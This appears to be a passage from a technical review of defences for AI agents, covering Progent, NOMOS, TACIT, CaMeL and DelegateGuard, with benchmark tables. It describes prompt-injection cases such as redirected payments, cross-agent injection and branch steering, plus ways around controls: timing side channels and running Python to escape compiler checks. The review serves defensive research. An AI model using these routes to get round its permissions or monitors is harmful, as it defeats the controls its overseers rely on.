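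MiniScope minimises the permissions for a given plan, but the plan may need more permissions than the task does. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of an agent that can produce a report either by processing confidential records on the company's own computer or by sending them to an outside service. Only the outside service requires permission to disclose the records. If the agent's plan uses that service, the solver will include the permission because the plan needs it.

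### Progent: rules written for each request

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a Slack message's recipient being `alice`. Forbidding rules take priority, and any call that no rule allows is blocked.

The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. A request such as "do what Alice's email asks" doesn't specify which tools the agent will need, so the model may propose new rules after each tool result. Because an attacker may have written that result, Progent compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. If the solver finds no such call, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, either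 from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. This is the subsumption check used for delegated tokens, applied to one agent's rules over time.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to run the agent and write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the shares were 70.3% and 3.9%. The tests automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The low rates are therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules, but they don't show whether the approval step works. Only 6% of changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a careful user would have had few to review.

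Yu and colleagues quote a cost of about three percentage points in completed tasks from an earlier version of the Progent paper (79.4% to 76.3%). When they ran Progent themselves on the banking tasks, with gemma-4-26B both as the agent and as the author of the rules, it did worse:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
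| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent were on two tasks that asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. One of them asked the agent to pay "like last month". Rules derived from such a request can't specify the account, so Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS blocked the attacker's account because its rules came from the bank's policy. But for one of these bills it also blocked the real payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. There were only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between the two systems in ordinary work may be due to chance.

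### Who should write the limits

| Source of the limits | Labour | Typical error | Exposure to manipulated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes rules | An engineer writes and updates every rule | Overlooked clauses and exceptions | None while writing, though the facts that the rules test may be false |
| A model writes rules for each task (Progent) | Little, apart from approvals | Rules too loose or too tight when the request is vague | High when the model revises rules after reading tool results |
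| Software derives rules from a policy (NOMOS) | Someone writes the policy and the list of conditions, then reviews the rules | Rules that can't work, or that cover more or less than the clause | None while deriving, though the facts that the rules test may be false |
| Software selects scopes for a plan (MiniScope) | Users approve new scopes | A poor plan, or a scope much broader than the call | High, because injected text can change the plan |

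Writing rules by hand did not prevent errors. The airline rules had the basic economy mistake, and an audit found that the shop rules missed an improper refund and two exchanges of an item for itself. Agents completed 42.8% of the airline tasks with the hand-written rules and 47.6% with the rules NOMOS derived. That small difference is a weak reason to prefer derived rules, but it suggests that a company with a clear policy can save the labour of writing rules by hand without losing much.

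Fixed rules can also fail when the facts they rely on are false or misread. NOMOS allows an agent to delete a file if the user has mentioned its number. In two attacks on the office setting, the agent deleted files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders because the user's request happened to contain a numbered list.

Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can lead to a request for broader permissions than the task needs. They want tests of such systems to report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks stopped. By that standard, policy-derived rules suit a bank or an airline, where the same few operations recur and a mistake is expensive. A personal assistant's tasks vary too much for a written policy, so it makes more sense to set limits for each task and have the user approve any expansion.

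### What a correct gate guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a February paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, set out what any of these rules can guarantee once they are in place. They call the enforcement point a gate. For each proposed action a, with its parameters and context, the gate computes

σ(a, parameters, context) = allow or deny

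The guarantee is that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies to be carried out. It requires that every action pass through the gate, that the gate always return the same result for the same inputs, and that it contain no language model. Only the gate can have an action carried out, and it does so only when σ returns "allow". Injected text can change what the model proposes, but not what σ returns for a given proposal.

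The practical difficulty is in meeting the conditions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several common frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorise each call. A different kind of failure occurred in the NOMOS tests, where one of the 40 remaining violations at the shop was a call that the live gate allowed, although the same rules refused it when Yu and colleagues replayed the conversation.

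The guarantee also applies to the rules as written in σ, which may differ from what the organisation wanted. In the travel setting, the policy allowed only calendar events that the user had asked for, but the derived rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so an injected event passed even though the gate was working correctly.

Bhattarai and Vu report no experiments, but they propose targets for a usable gate, including a median delay under 50 milliseconds and a drop of less than 10% in completed tasks. NOMOS easily meets the delay target. It meets the task-completion target in the travel setting, roughly meets it in banking, and misses it by a wide margin in office work and Slack.

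### Is safety under fixed permissions undecidable?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security by a different group from Progent's, appear to contradict this guarantee. They argue that fixed permissions can't govern agents, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay within them. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish, which no program can answer in every case:

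1. Suppose a perfect verifier could tell, for any agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action.
2. Take any program M and build an agent with these instructions: run M, and if it finishes, call `DELETE_ROOT`, which is forbidden.
3. The agent attempts the forbidden call only if M finishes. The verifier's answer about the agent would therefore reveal whether M finishes.
4. No program can reveal that for every M, so the perfect verifier cannot exist.

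The proof is sound, but it concerns predicting what an agent will attempt. A gate only has to check each proposed call against a list of permitted calls, which is easy even when the agent is unpredictable. If the same agent runs behind a gate that denies `DELETE_ROOT`, it makes that call only if M finishes, and the gate then blocks it. The gate therefore prevents the deletion without anyone having to find out whether M finishes.

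The survey also objects to checking one step at a time, because a harmless command that lists files may prepare for one that deletes them all. A gate that forbids the deletion can still block it, regardless of earlier steps. The objection is stronger when every step is permitted and only the combination does harm. Rules about an agent's history, like those in *Bounded Agents*, can block such combinations, but only if somebody has listed them.

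An agent can still misuse the actions it is permitted to take. In the survey's example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. Both uses involve the same permitted call, so a gate that checks only the permission will allow both. A narrower rule could limit the agent to messages from certain colleagues, but someone would have to know in advance which messages the task needs. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit. They distinguish authorisation, which their gate enforces, from overall safety, which also depends on what an agent does with the actions it is allowed.

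The survey proposes comparing a score for trust in the agent's current information and intentions with a score for the action's risk, and asking a person when the margin is small. That could help with the email example if the agent had just read a suspicious web page. But someone has to calculate the trust score, and a wrong score would allow a theft or block legitimate work. The comparison is more useful as an extra reason to refuse an action than as a replacement for fixed limits.

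The undecidability result also applies directly when a tool runs any program the model writes. The gate then receives one call, "run this program", and no checker can determine for every program whether it will delete a file. The gate can refuse every program it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones, or it can run programs where there is nothing important to delete.

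## TACIT: checking an agent's code against its permissions before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system that blocks any program it can't show to be safe. The researchers work at EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

With TACIT, an agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. These programs can reach files, the network and other software only through a library that comes with TACIT. Before a program runs, a compiler, the software that translates code into a form a computer can run, checks it. If the code uses a permission it doesn't have, the compiler rejects it and the agent gets an error message. TACIT runs as a Model Context Protocol server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to it without changes.

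### Types, pure functions and capture sets

A type specifies what kind of value something is. In Scala, `String` is the type of text and `Int` is the type of whole numbers. A function that counts the letters in a text has the type `String -> Int`, because it takes text and returns a whole number. If a programmer gives this function a date, the compiler reports an error before the program runs.

A pure function computes a result from its input and does nothing else. A function that counts letters is pure, but if it also saves the count in a file, it is no longer pure because it changes something outside itself. In most languages both versions have the same type, so the compiler can't distinguish them.

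Scala can distinguish them through an experimental feature called capture checking. It adds a capture set to a type, listing the capabilities that a value of that type may use. A capability here is an ordinary program value, such as an open file, that code can use only if it has a reference to it, as in Miller's `cat` example. The function that saves its count has the type `String ->{file} Int`. The pure one has an empty capture set, which Scala writes as a plain arrow.

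When a program passes a function to other code, the compiler checks that

captures(function) ⊆ captures that the receiving code allows

This applies the subset rule for delegated tokens to a piece of code. The compiler infers most capture sets, so programmers and agents rarely have to write them.

The check avoids the halting problem because a capture set lists what code may use, which can be more than it actually uses. Suppose a function runs a long calculation and writes to a file only if the calculation finishes. It may be impossible to tell whether the calculation will finish, but the function refers to the file either way. The file is therefore in its capture set, and the compiler rejects the function wherever the rules require a pure one.

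### A program that compiles and one that does not

The following program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues, tidies up a secret key:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val secret = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")
  val tidy   = secret.map(text => text.trim.toUpperCase)
  println(tidy)
}
```

1. The first line asks for access to the folder `/data`. The code between the braces may use it.
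2. The second line reads the key. The result has the type `Classified[String]`, a sealed container with text inside. The agent's code has no way to take the text out.
3. The third line uses `map`, which applies a function to the text inside the container and seals the result. `map` accepts only pure functions. This one removes spaces and changes the letters to capitals, which needs no capabilities, so the program compiles.
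4. The last line prints the result. The agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

The second program tries to copy the key into an ordinary file:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val secret  = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")
  val outFile = access("/data/notes.txt")
  secret.map(text => outFile.write(text))
}
```

The program has permission to read the key and permission to write to `notes.txt`. A check on each call separately would allow both. But the function in the last line uses `outFile`, and the compiler reports a mismatch:

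```
Found:    (text: String) ->{outFile} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
```

`Unit` is the result type of a function that returns nothing useful. The function's capture set is {outFile}, which is not a subset of the empty set, so nothing in the program runs. Printing the key or sending it over the network from inside `map` fails for the same reason.

An agent in the safety tests wrote a program much like this one, except that its output file was in the folder for secrets. The agent may have been trying to save a document where it belonged. The compiler rejected the program anyway, because an ordinary `write` could go to any file. The library has a separate function, `writeClassified`, that saves sealed text only to files in protected folders.

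### A permission that ends with its block

The file permission in these programs lasts only until the closing brace. A careless or hostile agent might try to keep it for longer by returning a function that uses it:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  () => access("/data/report.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the report only when the program calls it on the last line, after the permission has ended. The compiler rejects this because the function's capture set includes the file-system capability, which exists only inside the block, and the type of the block's result can't refer to it. Returning the file itself fails too, since a file's type records which file-system capability it came from. The program would compile if the block read the report and returned the text, because text is ordinary data and doesn't carry the permission out of the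 block.

A stolen delegation token may keep working until it expires. TACIT avoids this period of exposure because the compiler rejects any code that could use a permission outside its block.

The compiler leaves some checks to the library, which makes them while the program runs. An agent's program may work out a file's path only as it runs, so the library checks that the path is inside the permitted folder. It also checks commands and internet addresses against lists that the program must state when it requests access. Requesting access requires a capability, so a program can't request network access from inside `map` and send a secret that way.

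### Keeping secrets from the cloud model

Most agents run on a model in another company's data centre, so whatever their tools return goes there too. Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model as a possible attacker. TACIT therefore has two output channels, one to the user's own screen and one to the agent. Both carry ordinary text, but the agent receives asterisks in place of sealed text.

An agent can still do useful work with text it can't read. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a secret contract. The agent writes a program that passes the sealed contract to the function `chat`, which sends it to a second model that the user trusts, typically one running on the user's own computer. The summary comes back sealed. The user reads it on the screen and asks how long it is, and the agent writes `summary.map(text => text.length)`. The user sees the number, but the agent again sees only asterisks.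 By then the file permission from the first request has ended, but the sealed summary is still available.

The second model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the contract can't make it send anything. The instruction could still make the summary wrong, for instance by telling the model to leave out a penalty clause. The types also can't guarantee that the service behind `chat` discards each contract before it handles the next request, so whoever runs the service has to ensure that.

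The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library (about 1,000 lines), the software that runs the compiled programs, and the local model if there is one. The agent's code must also use a "safe mode", which forbids features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as forcing a value to have a different type. Library programmers can exempt their own code from safe mode, but must then make sure it is safe by other means.

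Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one, checked in Lean, for a version that sorts capabilities into kinds. But Odersky and colleagues had not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees, so a mistake in the compiler or the library could still leak a secret.

### The safety test

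Odersky and colleagues built a sample programming project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They gave agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the functions of a web service or summarising a secret incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five of these requests asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as a system administrator's emergency.

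They ran all 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets in sealed containers and once with the secrets as ordinary text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model and trials | Secure with typed secrets | Secure with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
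| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without typed secrets there were 13 leaks, 10 of them from the 11 malicious requests. Only 3 of the 240 trials with injections leaked anything. The test therefore provides good evidence that a model may reveal secrets when a user asks cleverly, but little evidence about how much TACIT helps against injections, which the models mostly resisted on their own.

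The design should produce these perfect scores, since an agent can't print text that its code can't unseal. The scores show that the software works as intended on these tasks, but they cover only the agent's output. A person at the user's terminal would presumably still see the keys on the private channel, so TACIT protects secrets from the cloud model more than from an impostor at the keyboard.

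With Sonnet, agents completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with typed secrets and 83.3% without them. With MiniMax, they completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Sonnet's improvement may not be real, since Odersky and colleagues suggest that the model often ran out of time in the trials without typed secrets, or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also adapted the four settings of AgentDojo to TACIT and ran 963 attacks on each of two older models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. AgentDojo scored one attack as successful. A user had asked to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, and the attack counted as a success because the second hotel's name appeared in the answer. Nothing in TACIT's rules forbids showing public reviews to a user, so this is mainly a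 fault in the scoring.

The AgentDojo result depends less on pure functions than the first test's result does. To pay a bill from a sealed file, an agent has to send money to an account number it can't read. This version of TACIT seems to have allowed some actions inside `map`, because the instructions for these trials mention side effects there. If so, most of the protection came from hiding the attacker's text from the model that wrote the programs.

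### How well agents write typed Scala

A safe language is of little use if models can't write it. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, the customer service test that Yu and colleagues used for NOMOS, and averaged ten runs of each task:

| Model | Airline, tool calls → Scala | Shop, tool calls → Scala |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% |
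| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues think models benefit from knowing exactly what each function returns and from the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax repaired 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with the usual tools. The difference is five faults, which could easily be chance.

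Depending on the model and the setting, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs on τ²-bench needed another attempt, and those usually compiled after one or two retries. Many of the errors were unrelated to permissions. For example, models often failed to double the dollar sign in Scala text, as the language requires. Checking a program took less than a second.

These results show that models can write Scala about as well as they make tool calls. They don't measure how hiding data from the agent would affect its performance, because the airline and shop functions returned ordinary data that the agent could read. A company would also have to describe its own tools in Scala, which took a few hundred lines each for the airline and the shop.

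### CaMeL: following data while the program runs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also has a model write a program, but tracks the data while the program runs. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL extends his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and plans the work. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't use tools.

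Separating the models isn't enough by itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a fourth step, because the program is written before any model reads the email. But the instruction can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The program then sends the reminder to the attacker, or, in a similar task, a confidential document.

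CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag. Sources record where a value came from, and Readers record who may see it. CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, although a tag describes data and doesn't give anyone the right to use anything. The address inherits the email's tags because the program derived it from the email. Before step 3, CaMeL applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can ask the user.

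TACIT's agent reads ordinary files and web pages as it works, so an injection in one of them can still lead it to do anything its permissions allow. CaMeL's planner avoids this because it never reads untrusted text. But TACIT's agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected, and it can use far more of its programming language than CaMeL's planner, which writes Python but can't define its own functions.

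They also stop a program at different points. TACIT rejects a forbidden use of a secret before the program starts, while CaMeL may already have fetched files and paid for several model calls before it reaches a step its policy forbids.

### How much work CaMeL gets done

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with little loss of useful work. In later tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the system that paper proposes. These tests used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

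*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests that CaMeL's policies account for much of the drop in completed tasks. In one group of tests, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded when the policies were off. CaMeL blocked every attack with them on, but completed far fewer tasks. The paper also traces one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original tests to the same scoring fault as TACIT's hotel case. In the other, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent.

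Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's share of completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for Gemini but generous for o4-mini:

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL / TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL / TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% / 56.9% | 62.5% / 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% / 50.5% | 81.4% / 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% / 40.0% | 68.6% / 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% / 64.3% | 74.3% / 68.6% |

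CaMeL's 1.4% for travel is so far below its other results that it may be an error. With o4-mini, TACIT did worse in all four settings, by 28.5 points in office work and 21 in Slack. The CaMeL figures come from its original paper, so differences between the two test setups may explain some of the gap.

Willison likes CaMeL because it relies on ordinary security engineering instead of using a second model to estimate whether text is malicious. He worries about the burden on users, because someone must write and maintain the policies, and a user who has to approve too many actions may start to approve all of them.

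### CaMeL on screens, in advance and between agents

Some agents work by looking at a screen and clicking, which is hard to plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans averaged 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 of the test tasks without protection. With this version of CaMeL, it completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

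An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan but may be able to choose which branch the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan for cookie notices and clicked the advertisement. Checking the screen against the page's code, or against a second model's opinion, did not reliably prevent such attacks.

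*CaMeLoT* makes CaMeL more like TACIT by checking the plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it reports the path to the planner, which can then write a better plan. Searching every path also lets it enforce rules about order. For example, a rule can require a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer, or to eventually close every ticket it opens.

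Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts that are available only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. In a run of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack, the policies led both CaMeL and *CaMeLoT* to block the plan in 17.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack:

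1. The first agent read the applicants' records from a database. An attacker had planted an instruction there to email the data to an outside address.
2. The orchestrating agent received the records as untrusted data and had its quarantined model summarise them.
3. It put the summary into a message that asked a third agent to notify Julie.
4. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction and added the email.

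Every agent followed the rules, but the untrusted text became a trusted request when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting each message into instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving agent's planner can't see.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, with CaMeL's policies turned off. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the split messages. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. In a second benchmark, of industrial tasks, separate copies of CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planners seem to lose less. Splitting the messages lowered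 it by another 3.2 points on average.

### DelegateGuard: narrowing the purpose and the destination

TACIT's types separate secret data from ordinary data but don't record what the data is for. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, put this information into the grant that one agent gives another. Suppose a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrating agent asks a helper to format it:

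| | Orchestrating agent's grant | Helper's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |

A grant also names its holder and limits further delegation. As with delegation tokens, each part of a child grant must fit within the parent's. If the helper follows an instruction in the contract to send the text to an outside website, the enforcement point blocks the transfer because the website isn't among the helper's permitted destinations. Cancelling the orchestrating agent's grant also cancels the helper's.

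The agent states the purpose of each action itself, so a manipulated agent can state a false one. The list of destinations provides more of the protection, because an agent can't bypass it by misstating its purpose.

Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacked workflows with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Data leaked in 38 of them without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. The agents completed all 45 matching workflows that had no attack. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read and included details of a secret software flaw.

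No refinement of the grants could have prevented this, as Tran-Truong and colleagues prove:

1. Suppose the enforcement point looks at the holder, purpose, data labels, operation and destination of a message, but not at its text.
2. Suppose also that it permits some harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read.
3. A message with a secret in it can match the harmless one in every respect that the enforcement point checks.
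4. The enforcement point must therefore permit that message too.

One alternative is to scan the text for secrets. In a separate test with 26 attacks, such a scanner stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages. DelegateGuard let three attacks through and blocked no legitimate messages.

TACIT would stop an agent from posting sealed text in a public comment, because the agent's code can't put the text there. It would also block a harmless comment based on that text until someone with the right to unseal the text read the comment and released it. This step seems right for an unpublished software flaw, but it would be tiresome for every routine review.

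DelegateGuard relies on a trusted program to write the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside website to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the enforcement point worked correctly.

### What TACIT can't prevent

TACIT's file permission has the same weakness as Railway's tokens. It limits an agent to a folder, but not to particular operations. Code that can read a file in the folder can also overwrite or delete it, and the compiler will accept a program that deletes every file there. A company could add a read-only permission to the library, but someone has to anticipate the need for it. The types also don't show whether an action is sensible, so a program that cancels the wrong flight can still be valid.

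TACIT protects secrets only if somebody has marked them. If PocketOS had put its Railway token in a protected folder, and its agent could work only through TACIT, the agent would have received a sealed token and could not have put it in a web request. But the token was in a file unrelated to the task, and TACIT returns files outside the protected folders as ordinary text. An agent that also has a normal command line can bypass TACIT.

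An agent can also use external commands to bypass the compiler's checks. If it has permission to run Python, it can open the secret file with a Python program, which the Scala compiler never checks. Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only a few specific commands, such as `git diff`, and using a sandbox.

A pure function can still leak a secret through the time it takes to run. An agent could pass `map` a function that finishes at once if the first letter of a password is in the first half of the alphabet, and otherwise runs for ten seconds. The result is sealed, but the agent can measure the delay. Each attempt reveals very little, so this matters more for a short password than for a long contract.

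TACIT also relies on two Scala features, capture checking and safe mode, that were experimental when Odersky and colleagues wrote. Their rules may change, and models have seen few examples of them. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a second agent system built on capture checking. Odersky and colleagues think other languages could support the approach, but most would first need a way to track capabilities in types.

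The TACIT paper does not test the system with several agents. In principle, an agent could give a helper some of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject any code from the helper that used others. But CaMeL also worked for single agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues later found the gap between agents. TACIT would have to keep secrets sealed as they pass from one agent to another, and an ordinary message between agents could still contain an injection.
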